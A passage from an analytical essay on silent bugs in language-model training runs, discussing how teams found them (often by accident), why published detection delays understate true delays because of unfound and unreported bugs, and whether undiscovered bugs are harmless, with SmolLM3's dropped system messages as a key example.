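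Reading code, data or the model's answers exposed a wider range of bugs, including GPT-4.5's faulty sum, Marin 8B's position settings and the failure of GPT-3's filter. SmolLM3's deleted system messages are the clearest case of a bug that benchmarks missed. The model ignored the Hugging Face team's instructions to take on a persona, such as a pirate. Nearly two-thirds of the examples in the trial mixture came from collections of conversations built around such instructions, but correcting the error did not change the benchmark scores. The mistake wasted little computing time, because each trial took 90 minutes or less on eight GPUs.

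Engineers who look for a bug by reading code can't read all of it and have to choose where to start. GPT-4.5's engineers had ranked the correct explanation last, so they had little reason to start with that part of the code.

The BLOOM team found its drifting weights by accident. The TinyLlama team probably found its extra end markers by accident too, and removed them while rebuilding its dataset. Bloomberg's team found its bug partly by accident, while investigating a different problem. Nothing in the training curves had pointed to any of these three bugs, so the teams might have missed them if they had been working on something else that week.

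Nobody has published how the teams noticed nine of the 28 bugs, so fuller records could considerably change the differences between detection routes.

### Bugs that nobody found

A bug has a recorded delay only if somebody finds it. Suppose ten bugs take effect on the first day of a 100-day run, and the staff find six of them, after 1, 2, 5, 10, 12 and 30 days. The average delay of the known bugs is 10 days. The other four are still there on day 100, so each has lasted at least 100 days. The average for all ten is therefore at least

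(60 + 4 × 100) / 10 = 46 days

This is more than four times the average the staff would calculate from their logbook. The median also rises, from 7.5 days for the known bugs to 21 days for all ten.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Their statistical methods for dealing with it depend on knowing how many patients are left. Nobody knows how many bugs remain in a finished model, so the average for real training runs can't be corrected in the same way.

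Developers then choose which of the known bugs to write about, and this can raise the published average delay, because bugs caught within an hour are less interesting to describe. If the team in the example described only the three bugs that took longest to find, readers would calculate an average delay of about 17 days. That is longer than the average for the six bugs the team found, but still much shorter than the average for all ten.

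The number of published bugs also depends on how much a team writes. Marin and SmolLM3 account for ten of the table's 28 rows, probably because both teams set out to describe their mistakes. *ML Engineering* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) lists public logbooks or chronicles for only six runs between 2021 and 2023, and three of those runs appear in the table. We can't infer from this that half of all training runs have a silent bug, or that runs without a public logbook had fewer.

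Larger collections of bugs also leave out the ones that nobody solved. For their survey of 88 silent errors, Jiang and colleagues searched GitHub for closed reports labeled with or containing "correctness" or "silent", and discussion forums for posts that mentioned "silent" or "bug". They kept cases that were well documented, had a clear cause, seemed reproducible and had a significant effect. These criteria were sensible for building a debugging tool, but many of the reports the researchers rejected were incomplete or poorly understood.

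Leaving bugs with unknown delays out of an average can also make detection look faster than it was. GPT-NeoX-20B's delay is unknown, but it must have been long, because the team noticed the extra LayerNorm too late to restart.

### Whether undiscovered bugs matter

Undiscovered bugs may be mostly harmless, because a very damaging bug would probably have produced a symptom that someone investigated. Several known bugs support this view. Tests found no loss of performance from GPT-NeoX-20B's extra LayerNorm or OLMo 2's z-loss mismatch, and Bloomberg's misapplied weight decay may have done no harm either.

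SmolLM3, by contrast, is strong evidence that a serious bug can go unnoticed. The seeding error removed much of the benefit of the model's larger size, and a team with no earlier model for comparison could have finished the run and concluded that its recipe was mediocre.

Marin's old shuffle may also have been making the model slightly worse while the validation curve still looked normal. Marin reports that all validation losses improved after the switch to the new shuffle, though the new data mixture could account for all of that improvement.

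The errors that teams chose to tolerate are a poor guide to how harmful undiscovered bugs are. EleutherAI had already decided it was too late to restart when it tested the effect of its extra LayerNorm. OpenAI kept GPT-3 because retraining was too expensive. Jiang and colleagues observe that users may accept a worse model to avoid paying for another run, so a tolerated error isn't necessarily small. Most of the errors in their survey produced worse or incorrect models, partly because the researchers selected errors with a significant effect.

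Undiscovered bugs probably have smaller effects on average than known ones, at least on the loss and common benchmarks, because staff check those. There is much less reason to expect small effects on behavior that nobody tests. For example, SmolLM3's missing system messages had no visible effect on any benchmark the team used, but they left the model unable to follow a basic kind of instruction.
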